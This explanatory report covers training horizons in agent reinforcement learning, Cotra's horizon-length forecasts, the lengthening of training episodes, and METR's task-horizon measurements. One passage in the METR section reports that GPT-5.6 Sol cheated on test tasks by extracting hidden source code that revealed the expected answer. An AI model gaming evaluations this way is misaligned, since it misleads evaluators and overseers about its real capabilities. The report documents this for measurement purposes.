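# Longer training horizons in agent reinforcement learning and the question of whether AI myopia is permanent

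## What is a training horizon, and how does it differ from the delay of an outcome?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that the actions behind high scores become more likely. Developers use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, as agents that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The score can reflect only what has happened by the time of scoring, so later consequences, however important, don't affect what the system learns from that attempt. Disregard for consequences beyond some point in time is usually called myopia.

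In 2023, a typical attempt in language-model training was a single reply to a prompt. Some attempts now run for hours. It is unclear whether attempts will keep getting longer until training includes outcomes that take years, or whether the growth will stop because real-world results take too long to arrive. The question is also confusing because people use "horizon" for several different lengths of time.

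### Rewards, returns and discounting

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the standard reinforcement learning setting. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In a language model, the policy is the network, and training changes its weights. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task from the start to the score, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards.

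Training aims to maximise the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Training favours more short-sighted policies when γ is closer to 0.

Two formulas convert the discount factor γ into a number of steps. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so an agent that earns one point per step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) points. The half-life is ln 2 / (−ln γ), the number of steps after which a reward counts for half its value. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the half-life is 69. Rewards beyond either length still count, but less the later they come. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37%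 of its value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004%.

Researchers discount rewards partly for mathematical convenience. If a task can go on forever, the undiscounted sum of rewards may be infinite. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the return stays finite, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and the classical solution methods have strong convergence guarantees. So the discount factor in a published system need not reflect anyone's view of how much the future matters.

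The half-life and the effective horizon are both counted in steps, and a step can take any amount of time. OpenAI (2018) converted steps into seconds for OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. A game lasts 45 minutes on average, and the system made about 20,000 moves in that time. During one training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. In a later paper on the same system, Pachocki, Petrov and colleagues (2019) instead multiplied the effective horizon by the 0.133 seconds of game time in each step, which gives a little over seven minutes for a γ of 0.9997. Even with that γ, a victory at the end of an average game counted for only about a quarter of one percent of its full value at the first move. Most of the reward came long before the end of the game, from running tallies such as net worth and kills.

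If one step is a day, γ has to be about 0.9996 for a reward five years away to count for half its value. At γ = 0.99, the same reward would count for roughly one hundred-millionth of its value. Setting γ to 0.9996 is easy, but the reward cannot enter the sum until it has been observed, which means waiting five years.

### The end of the episode as a cutoff

In language-model training, developers usually set γ to 1, so later rewards are not discounted. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls this standard for tasks of finite length, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes it as typical of training in which the only reward comes at the end of each episode, from a verifiable result. With a single final reward and γ = 1, the return at every step equals that reward, however long the attempt.

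The weight on a consequence then has a different shape. Under discounting it slopes away gradually. Without discounting it is flat up to the end of the episode and zero from there on. A program that crashes one second before scoring can lose the agent the whole reward, and a program that crashes one second afterwards costs it nothing. The length of the episode, which is the training horizon, therefore sets how far ahead the training signal reaches. (Whether the trained model also ends up indifferent to later events is a separate question.)

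Some agent training does discount later rewards. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, includes a game in which the model guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether the number is larger or smaller. With lower values of the discount factor γ, a small model learned to finish in fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 turns needed by the best strategy, repeated halving. GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, does not provide this incentive to finish sooner, and developers who use it have tuned the maximum number of turns instead.

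*ProCredit* (2026) works out the same effect for longer agent tasks with γ = 0.95 per turn, an effective horizon of only 20 turns. An extra turn that changes nothing multiplies every later reward by another 0.95. In its experiments, which compared groups of attempts at the same task, the shortest attempt earned the highest average credit in 92 to 94% of groups. In both cases the discount penalizes slowness. It changes how rewards within the episode are weighted but gives no weight to anything afterward, so the cutoff remains at the end of the episode even in these exceptions.

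### One program, three lengths of time

Suppose an agent takes two hours to write a billing program that would have taken a skilled programmer two days. Three years later, the tax rules have changed and someone has to update the program. That is when it becomes clear whether the program is maintainable, meaning that other people can change it without breaking it.

The training horizon is the length of the episodes on which developers trained the agent. If they trained it on attempts like this one, the training horizon is two hours of clock time. Researchers also measure it in steps or in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Converting tokens into hours requires knowing the speed of the model and its tools. The task horizon is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, which is two days here. The outcome delay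 is the calendar time between an action and the result by which the action should be judged, which is three years for maintainability.

Task horizon and outcome delay can both be months or years long, but a task horizon measures human labour rather than the wait for an outcome. A model with a three-year task horizon could do work that would take a human three years of labour. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures task horizons, leaves open whether such a model could complete a three-year project alone or only with a manager's feedback along the way, because its tasks include no repeated exchanges with a human.

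These lengths can also change independently. Faster chips might cut the agent's two hours to one, while the human would still need two days. A better model might take on a job that takes a human two months and finish it the same afternoon. Neither improvement would let anyone find out sooner whether the billing code was maintainable. A reviewer can grade the code immediately, and developers train models on such grades, but the grade is a prediction of the outcome and can be wrong.

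### Where the question came from

Much of the argument about horizons goes back to a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a "transformative" model, starting from biological quantities such as the computation that a human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her main formula has three factors:

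training computation = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and KPᵅ is the number of samples needed to train that many. H, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time when the task is predicting the next word, but may take years when the task is running a company.

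The cost of training is proportional to H. Cotra gives the example of a model with about three billion parameters that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. Assuming a horizon of one subjective hour, she estimated that training it would cost $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the same formula gives about $56,000. For a transformative model, her median estimate was 10³¹ FLOP if the typical horizon was about half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ if it was about nine hours, and 10³⁸ if it was a year. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

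Her case for a long horizon was that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection had tuned that ability over generations lasting months or years. The case for a shorter one was that H is an average. If nearly all of what a model must learn shows results within a second, and only a few simple things take 10,000 seconds, the average can stay close to one second. The result depends heavily on how quickly the need for longer examples falls off. In one version of her calculation, 80% of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, 80% of the rest to the next (ten times longer), and so on. This gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes. Using 20% instead of 80% gives 4.4 years.

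Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, debated this online. Kokotajlo was impressed by how much GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned from next-word prediction alone, and he expected that a lot of short-horizon training and a little practice on long tasks would be enough. Shah objected that horizon length is a property of the task. He thought a forecast should give different dates for a model that writes summaries and one that serves as a personal assistant, and he saw no other term in the formula that could account for the difference. But he granted that training on many short tasks, followed by a small amount of fine-tuning on long ones, would keep the average horizon low. Their estimates were closer than their arguments had suggested. Kokotajlo gave a 50% probability to short horizons, 20% to medium and 10% to long,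 while Shah gave 30%, 40% and 10%. When Shah moved all his probability to short horizons, his median date for transformative AI came forward by about ten years, to 2041.

In *AI Timelines*, a written debate he convened in 2023, Habryka described the horizon length hypothesis as the idea that the longer a task's feedback loops are, the harder it is for an AI to get good at it. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it in months or years. In the same debate, Kokotajlo thought that, given 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, 100 million or fewer tasks of a million seconds each (about twelve days) would probably be enough. If each prediction counts as one second, the predictions and the 100 million tasks contain equal amounts of experience, and the average horizon is two seconds. Cotra by then agreed that short-horizon language models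 "plus tinkering" looked like the default route, and called this the biggest adjustment in her forecast.

There is little direct evidence on the multiplier. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) varied the horizon in a toy environment built from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the scaling law and left its exponent alone, so training needed more computation, but the requirement did not grow faster with model size. The number of samples needed had a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon, so doubling the horizon less than doubled the total. That effect is milder than Cotra's rule, but the toy task lacked the sparse rewards that make real long tasks hard. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* questions whether forecasters can use the rule at all, because training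 on related or easier tasks first saves so much computation and even expert teams struggle to measure a task's horizon.

The record of Cotra's forecast does not settle the question either. A later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that she underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms), an error unrelated to H.

### The horizon gap

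Cotra measured her horizons in subjective time, which can pass much faster than clock time for a fast model. She imagined one spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in a few hours of clock time. She also noted that an agent may need to act only at the beginning of an episode, with the consequences then unfolding without it. Both points reduce the computation needed, but people would still have to wait three years to learn the outcome of the billing program.

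The horizon gap is the delay of an outcome divided by the training horizon, both measured in clock time. If maintainability takes three years to show and training episodes last two hours, the gap is about 13,000 (26,280 hours divided by 2). The gap depends on the outcome as much as on the agent. For a fault that a test suite catches within a minute, it is far below 1, and the training signal already reflects the fault. The gap for maintainability stays at about 13,000 even if the agent improves enough to do two months of human work in a two-hour episode.

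Closing the gap for an outcome means bringing the ratio down to 1, so that the result arrives before the score. Longer episodes do this, as would anything that made the true result arrive sooner. Early indicators can be useful, but they don't shorten the original delay. Episodes would have to double between thirteen and fourteen times to go from two hours to three years, though most of that time could be idle. Since an episode runs from the start to the score, a developer could store the program for three years and then score it, using almost no computation, but the model that wrote it would by then be three years old.

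## How much longer have training episodes become since 2023?

*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how training episodes have lengthened since 2023 as a change in what counts as one rollout. When developers trained chatbots on human preferences, a rollout was a string of tokens answering one prompt. For agents, it became a string of turns, each made up of one model output and the response from a tool or the environment.

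Training episodes first grew longer because reasoning models wrote much longer single replies, and agents later extended episodes over many replies. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, could write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before an answer. DeepSeek still trained it on single-turn tasks, so the model got no outside response until it received a score.

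Training over many turns became an active research area during 2025. LOOP, a low-memory algorithm, appeared in February, and AgentGym-RL, a training framework, appeared in September. The title of an August paper on search agents, *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao and colleagues), suggests how short most episodes still were. According to *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), earlier work generally either used a model with a small context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), such as 32,000 tokens, or used tasks that needed only 20 to 200 turns.

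Liu and colleagues trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning research papers, with attempts lasting up to six hours. Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Alibaba trained models to write whole software repositories from a description (*QWENGYRE*, 2026). Tai, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images (*Long-MDR*, 2026).

| Date | Training | Tokens | Turns | Clock time |
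|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chatbots trained on human preferences | one reply | 1 | – |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | one reply, up to tens of thousands | 1 | – |
| 2025 | Multi-turn agents, as Liu and colleagues summarise them | for example, a 32,000-token window | 20 to 200 | – |
| February 2026 | KLong, by Liu and colleagues | more than one context window | – | limits of 2, 4 and 6 hours |
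| September 2026 | 122-billion-parameter model, by Wang and colleagues | – | hundreds | mean of 1.93 hours |
| September 2026 | 2.4-trillion-parameter model, by Wang and colleagues | about 700,000 | hundreds | in 61.1% of tasks, the longest of 16 attempts took 4 hours or more |
| October 2026 | Long-MDR, by Tai and colleagues | 128,000-token window | limits of 25, 50 and 75 | up to 36 minutes for a batch of 512 attempts |

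Nearly all of the growth in clock time had happened by February 2026. KLong already had a six-hour limit then, and no later entry is longer. Between February and September, the size of the model that developers could train on attempts this long grew from 106 billion parameters to 2.4 trillion.

### Limits and actual lengths

Some entries in the table are limits and others are measured lengths, and the two can differ greatly. Tai and colleagues tripled the limit on tool turns during training, from 25 to 75, but the average number of tool calls per attempt rose only by half, from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five. Failed attempts used more calls than successful ones at every step. In a separate run that allowed 75 turns from the start, the model did about as well early in training as one limited to 25.

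The trained model did make some use of the extra turns later. On BrowseComp-V³, a test of web research with images, it scored 42.3% with a limit of 75 turns and 35.7% with a limit of 50. The lower score comes from a formal evaluation that also blocked web pages with published answers, so the turn limit may not explain the whole difference.

None of these attempts took long. Collecting a batch took an average of 14.8 minutes per step while the limit was 25 turns, and 25.3 minutes afterwards. The slowest batch took 36.2 minutes to collect. A whole batch of Long-MDR's attempts took less time than one average attempt at Alibaba, even though Long-MDR's token window and turn limit are among the largest in the table.

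KLong shows a different mismatch, between the length of attempts in training and in use. Reproducing a paper can take more than 12 hours, which Liu and colleagues considered infeasible for end-to-end reinforcement learning, so they trained in stages with timeouts of two, four and then six hours. When time ran out, a second language model graded the code written so far against criteria drawn up for that paper. The attempts were still too long for the context window, so Liu and colleagues cut each one into overlapping pieces and kept the task and the notes from reading the paper at the start of every piece.

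The agent learned to make longer attempts before reinforcement learning began. Liu and colleagues first trained it to imitate thousands of long attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On PaperBench, a benchmark for reproducing research papers, imitation lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9, and raised the score from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 57.3 after the two-hour stage, 58.7 after the four-hour stage and 62.6 after the six-hour stage.

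The longest training episodes helped even though they were shorter than the attempts the agent was already making. The biggest of the three gains came with the longest timeout, six hours, which fits the idea that agents can learn something from longer episodes that they can't learn from shorter ones. But each stage built on the one before, so the agent had also had the most training by then, and it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the gain came from longer episodes and how much from more training.

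### How Alibaba trained on attempts lasting hours

Long attempts can leave expensive processors idle. In Wang and colleagues' setup, each policy update on the repository task uses 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 512 attempts in total. The algorithm compares the 16 attempts at each task with one another, as GRPO does, so it can't learn from any of them until the slowest has finished. The wait hardly matters when replies take seconds, but when attempts take hours, one slow attempt can hold up the other 15 for a long time.

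Developers usually choose between two arrangements. In one, all the GPUs (the processors that run and train the model) work on attempts, and none can switch to training until the last attempt finishes. In the other, one fixed group of GPUs runs attempts while another trains, and the training group is often idle. Changing the split doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues moved half of the training machines over to running attempts, 12 policy updates took 7.7% longer, because many attempts tend to finish at around the same time and the smaller training group took longer to process them.

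The QwenGyre system divides the GPUs into cells that can change jobs one at a time. The 122-billion-parameter model used eight cells, each with room for 144 simultaneous attempts, for a total of 1,152. The system counts the unfinished attempts, including those waiting to start. When the count falls to 1,008, seven cells can handle the remaining attempts, so the eighth can move to training if enough complete groups are ready to learn from. A second cell can follow when the count falls to 864, and so on.

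The first cell to move holds the master copy of the model's weights. Cells that arrive later copy those weights and join the batch already in progress. In the main configuration, the system makes three policy updates before sending the new weights to the cells that run attempts.

Attempts continue when a cell changes jobs, because the agent's files and the program that controls it are on other machines, and a relay sends the agent's next request to a different cell. A cell takes about 8.5 seconds to switch to training and 3.5 seconds to switch back, which is negligible next to attempts lasting hours.

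The overlap has a cost, because the model has usually changed by the time the system learns from an attempt. This is staleness, the number of policy updates made between starting an episode and learning from it. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for its average:

mean staleness = φ + (μ − 1)/2

Here μ is the number of updates between releases of new weights, and φ is the amount of extra work, in batches, the system starts in advance. With φ = 0.5 and μ = 3, the average is 1.5 updates. Wang and colleagues kept this average equal when they compared QwenGyre with the two usual arrangements, so its speed did not come from learning on older attempts.

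The other practical problem is that attempts can run out of time. QwenGyre scores the files as they stand at the time limit, because giving every unfinished attempt zero would treat an almost complete repository the same as an empty one. During training, another model, Qwen 3.7-Max, grades the code with tests written independently of the agent. In the 122-billion-parameter run, 6.25% of attempts hit the agent's time limit, and the system still scored them and used them for training. Another 0.87% reached the overall time limit before receiving a valid score. The system discarded these because a missing score doesn't show that an attempt failed.

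In one attempt that Wang and colleagues examined, for example, the agent had to build a Python data-analytics toolkit with nine packages from a written specification. It made 636 requests to the model. It handed parts of the work to five sub-agents and replaced its own history with a summary when that history grew too long. Both techniques resemble the hierarchical methods discussed later. At one point the agent ran 259 tests with no failures, although one was skipped. A separate check then failed to find several of the packages because one sub-agent had been interrupted, so the main agent started another to redo the work.

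Unlike a single reply that is scored immediately, an episode this long gives the agent time to find and fix its own mistakes before it is scored.

### What the Alibaba timings show

For the 122-billion-parameter model, the average attempt took 1.93 hours. The longest of the 16 attempts at a task took 2.96 hours on average, and in 9.5% of tasks it took at least four. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Alibaba's flagship, was much slower. Among its tasks with complete timing records, the longest attempt took at least four hours in 61.1% and was stopped by the overall time limit in 38.2%, even though Wang and colleagues had extended the limit for this model. The recorded lengths therefore partly reflect the time limit the developers chose.

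The flagship run made 48 policy updates in 75.42 hours, an average of 94 minutes each. An update can take less time than the attempts it learns from because many attempts run at once and the next batch starts before the previous one has finished. The same 48 updates took 91.47 hours when all the GPUs switched together and 134.55 hours with a fixed split. The model's score on NL2RepoBench, the repository-writing benchmark, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

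The gain is good evidence that reinforcement learning works on attempts of this length, even for a very large model, but it is not evidence that the length caused it. All three arrangements trained on attempts of the same kind and reached similar training scores, and Wang and colleagues did not compare them with a run on shorter attempts. Each attempt gets only one score, however many tokens it contains, so the model learns little per token from long episodes.

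Total training hours can also mislead. The smaller model's training included 24,576 attempts (48 updates with 512 attempts each). At an average of 1.93 hours per attempt, that is about 47,000 hours of activity, or 5.4 years. But nearly all of it ran in parallel, and no attempt was scored on anything that happened more than a few hours after it started. Adding machines increases the total experience but doesn't change the delay before each score, and that limit matters far more when feedback takes a year.

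### Episodes that span several tasks

An episode can also get longer by including more than one task. Chen and colleagues, also mostly at Alibaba, give a model a sequence of tasks in the same environment. After each task, the model writes a note that appears in its instructions for the next one. Training rewards each step based on the scores for the current task and later tasks. Exploration during the first task can therefore be rewarded for improving the score on the fourth, even if it doesn't improve the score on the first.

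Their simplest test is a variant of FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Each new environment scrambles the four movement keys, and the player doesn't know which key does what. A player who starts next to a hole may fall in before finding out, so nobody can win every first game. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on sequences of four games. Its success rate rose from 18% to 45% on the first game and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The model had learned to work out the keys and write them down. The benefit carried over to harder versions with eight games in a row.

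The approach avoids one difficulty of long episodes because each task in the sequence has its own score, so a longer sequence provides proportionally more scores. Chen and colleagues also applied it to larger models. After training on three simulated science and engineering problems, a 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, a much newer Alibaba model, on new instances of those problems. However, they ran Qwen3.8-Max at a low reasoning setting, and their model had specialised in these problems.

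Performance improves across a sequence only if the tasks have something in common. In a simulated computer terminal, where the tasks were mostly unrelated, the model did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones.

*CRONOS* (2026) reports a similar result in robotics. Robot-control models carried out four tasks in a row, and nobody reset the scene between them. One group had trained in ordinary episodes, while the other had trained without resets and with a length setting four times as large (320 against 80). The groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after the longer training and 26% after the shorter, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. On the fourth, the longer training nearly doubled one model's success rate and tripled the other's. The longer training also helped on sequences the robots had not practised.

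Evidence for software agents in sessions without resets is thinner. In a news article, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Voss (2026) reports that Romain Froger and colleagues adapted two agent benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, so that files, memory and conversation history carry over from one task to the next. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable when the tasks were linked. Training on sequences of tasks made them more reliable, and the improvement transferred to unfamiliar kinds of task. Voss doesn't give the length of the sequences or the size of the improvement, so the article supports little more than the claim that training on sequences helps.

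Carrying work forward from one task to the next does not always help by itself. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports tests of five research agents that could do this, without any training. All five made faster progress on average within a fixed budget, mostly because they reached a first working solution sooner. When the comparison controlled for the timing and quality of that first solution and gave each agent the same number of tries, none kept an advantage. The extra history also did not help on every kind of task.

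A sequence of tasks could bring forward some of the consequences in the billing program example from the previous section. An agent might write the program in the first task and have to adapt it to new tax rules in the fourth, so writing code that is hard to change would reduce its reward within the same episode. But the developer would have invented those tax rules, and they would not be the ones that arrive three years later. Chen and colleagues leave open whether training in games and simulations would produce an agent that can keep a real code repository healthy over a long period.

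### What the table cannot show

Leading US laboratories seldom publish the length of their training episodes. The longest episodes in the table come from academic groups and Alibaba, and OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may train on longer ones. The table therefore gives only a lower limit on the maximum possible episode length. It is also a poor guide to typical practice, since researchers who train on unusually long episodes have more reason to report the length.

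Episode lengths are also hard to compare across units because no fixed rate converts turns or steps into time. KLong's attempts after imitation training work out to about 44 seconds per turn. OpenAI Five's Dota 2 games had far more steps than any episode in the table, although they usually ended within an hour. The rate also changes within a single attempt. Liu and colleagues found that their agent accumulated turns quickly while reading and writing code, and slowly while waiting for experiments to finish.

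An agent sends much of its history back to the model with every request, so a token count can include the same text once or hundreds of times, depending on the method. Wang and colleagues describe attempts of this kind as processing around a million tokens, including these repeats, but they count shared history only once when they chart the length of the smaller model's attempts. A context window limits how much text the model can see at one time, but an agent that summarises its history can work through far more than the window holds.

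Long records can also be examples for imitation rather than reinforcement learning episodes. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports agent trajectories that average 45,000 tokens. The team used trajectories for both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the average may be a poor measure of how long an attempt ran before it received a score. Long examples for imitation are much easier to obtain, because another model or a person has already done the work.

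### The gap that remains

Four hours is a reasonable round figure for the long end of published training episodes. Developers rarely reported how long a reply took to generate in 2023, but if it took half a minute, four hours is 480 times as long, or almost nine doublings in about three years.

A four-hour episode would have to be 42 times as long (5.4 doublings) to reach a result that takes a week to arrive, 2,190 times as long (11.1 doublings) to reach one that takes a year, and about 11,000 times as long (13.4 doublings) to reach one that takes five years.

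## What do measured task horizons show, and what do they leave out?

The tasks that models can complete have lengthened by about as much as training episodes have. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. By November 2026, the best models could reportedly complete tasks that take about a working week, nearly 700 times as long. If growth continues at a similar pace, models will be able to complete a full year of work within a few years. But the measurements stop when the model finishes the work, so they don't show how well it handles consequences that arrive a year later.

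### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's method, which measures a task's length by how long it takes people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

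The model then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff check for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a predicted chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as much as going from ten to twenty. One way to write the curve is:

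P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t = h. The 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%, is h × 4^(−1/β).

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

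### From minutes to a working week

The first five estimates below come from METR (2026), which re-tested models on an enlarged set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

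| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
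| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

METR found a statistical mistake in March 2026, and correcting it lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the table's 2025 figures are probably a little high.

The doubling time of the task horizon depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of about four months is also commonly cited, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. On METR's older set, it was 165 days since 2023, compared with 131 on the new set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the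 same.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the 50% point, it needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails, and it is running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task set as "nearly saturated". Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and has estimated the times for the rest.

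When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR did not consider any of these values reliable.

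METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, so the week is best treated as approximate.

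The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

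### Extrapolating to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the 50% horizon would reach a working year around January 2028 if it doubled every 89 days, September 2028 if it doubled every four months, or February 2030 if it doubled every 196 days.

The November figures give a similar answer. Going from a 40-hour week to 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take 20 months, until the summer of 2028. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon would move any of these dates by three and a half to eight months, while the disagreement about the doubling time moves them by two years.

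This arithmetic gives no reason for the trend to continue. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it saw no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, argues that the faster pace since 2024 will probably end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending on computation. A developer can move its budget from other kinds of training into reinforcement learning only once. The 3.6-month figure suggests that the slowdown hadn't started by November 2026, but it came from a new set of tasks, so the comparison with earlier rates is uncertain.

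### How errors add up over a long task

Repeated doubling sounds as if it should demand enormous improvements, but small gains in accuracy can be enough. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model must get every one right, and that it gets each right with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and with 99.9% accuracy it does so 90% of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the 50% horizon in steps:

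n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. The half-life of a discount factor is calculated the same way. Halving the error rate, for example by improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, doubles the length of task that the model can complete, even though the improvement would hardly show in a test of single steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models both the plan and the knowledge needed for a long but simple task, so the models could fail only by carrying out the plan wrongly. Larger models got through many more steps, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell during the task, because models made more mistakes once their context contained earlier ones. Reasoning before each answer countered this effect. Where the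 effect persists, pⁿ overestimates success on long tasks, because p falls as the task goes on.

By the simple formula, extending the horizon from 16 hours to a working year requires cutting the error rate to 1/125 of its present value. If a 16-hour task had 1,000 steps, the present rate would be about one fatal error per 1,400 steps. A working year at the same number of steps per hour would have 125,000 steps, and the rate would have to fall to about one fatal error per 180,000.

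A model can also reach a longer horizon by correcting its mistakes. If a model with 99% accuracy per step noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand would do lasting damage, and its horizon would rise from 69 steps to 693. Kwa and colleagues credit the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. However, very few of METR's tasks make early mistakes hard or impossible to undo, and the ability to recover would help less in tasks that do.

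Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a similar model in 2025 that uses time rather than steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's chance of failing is the same in every minute of a task, it succeeds half the time on tasks of length h (its 50% horizon), a quarter of the time on tasks of length 2h, and so on. Unlike METR's curve, this model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of 14 minutes or less.

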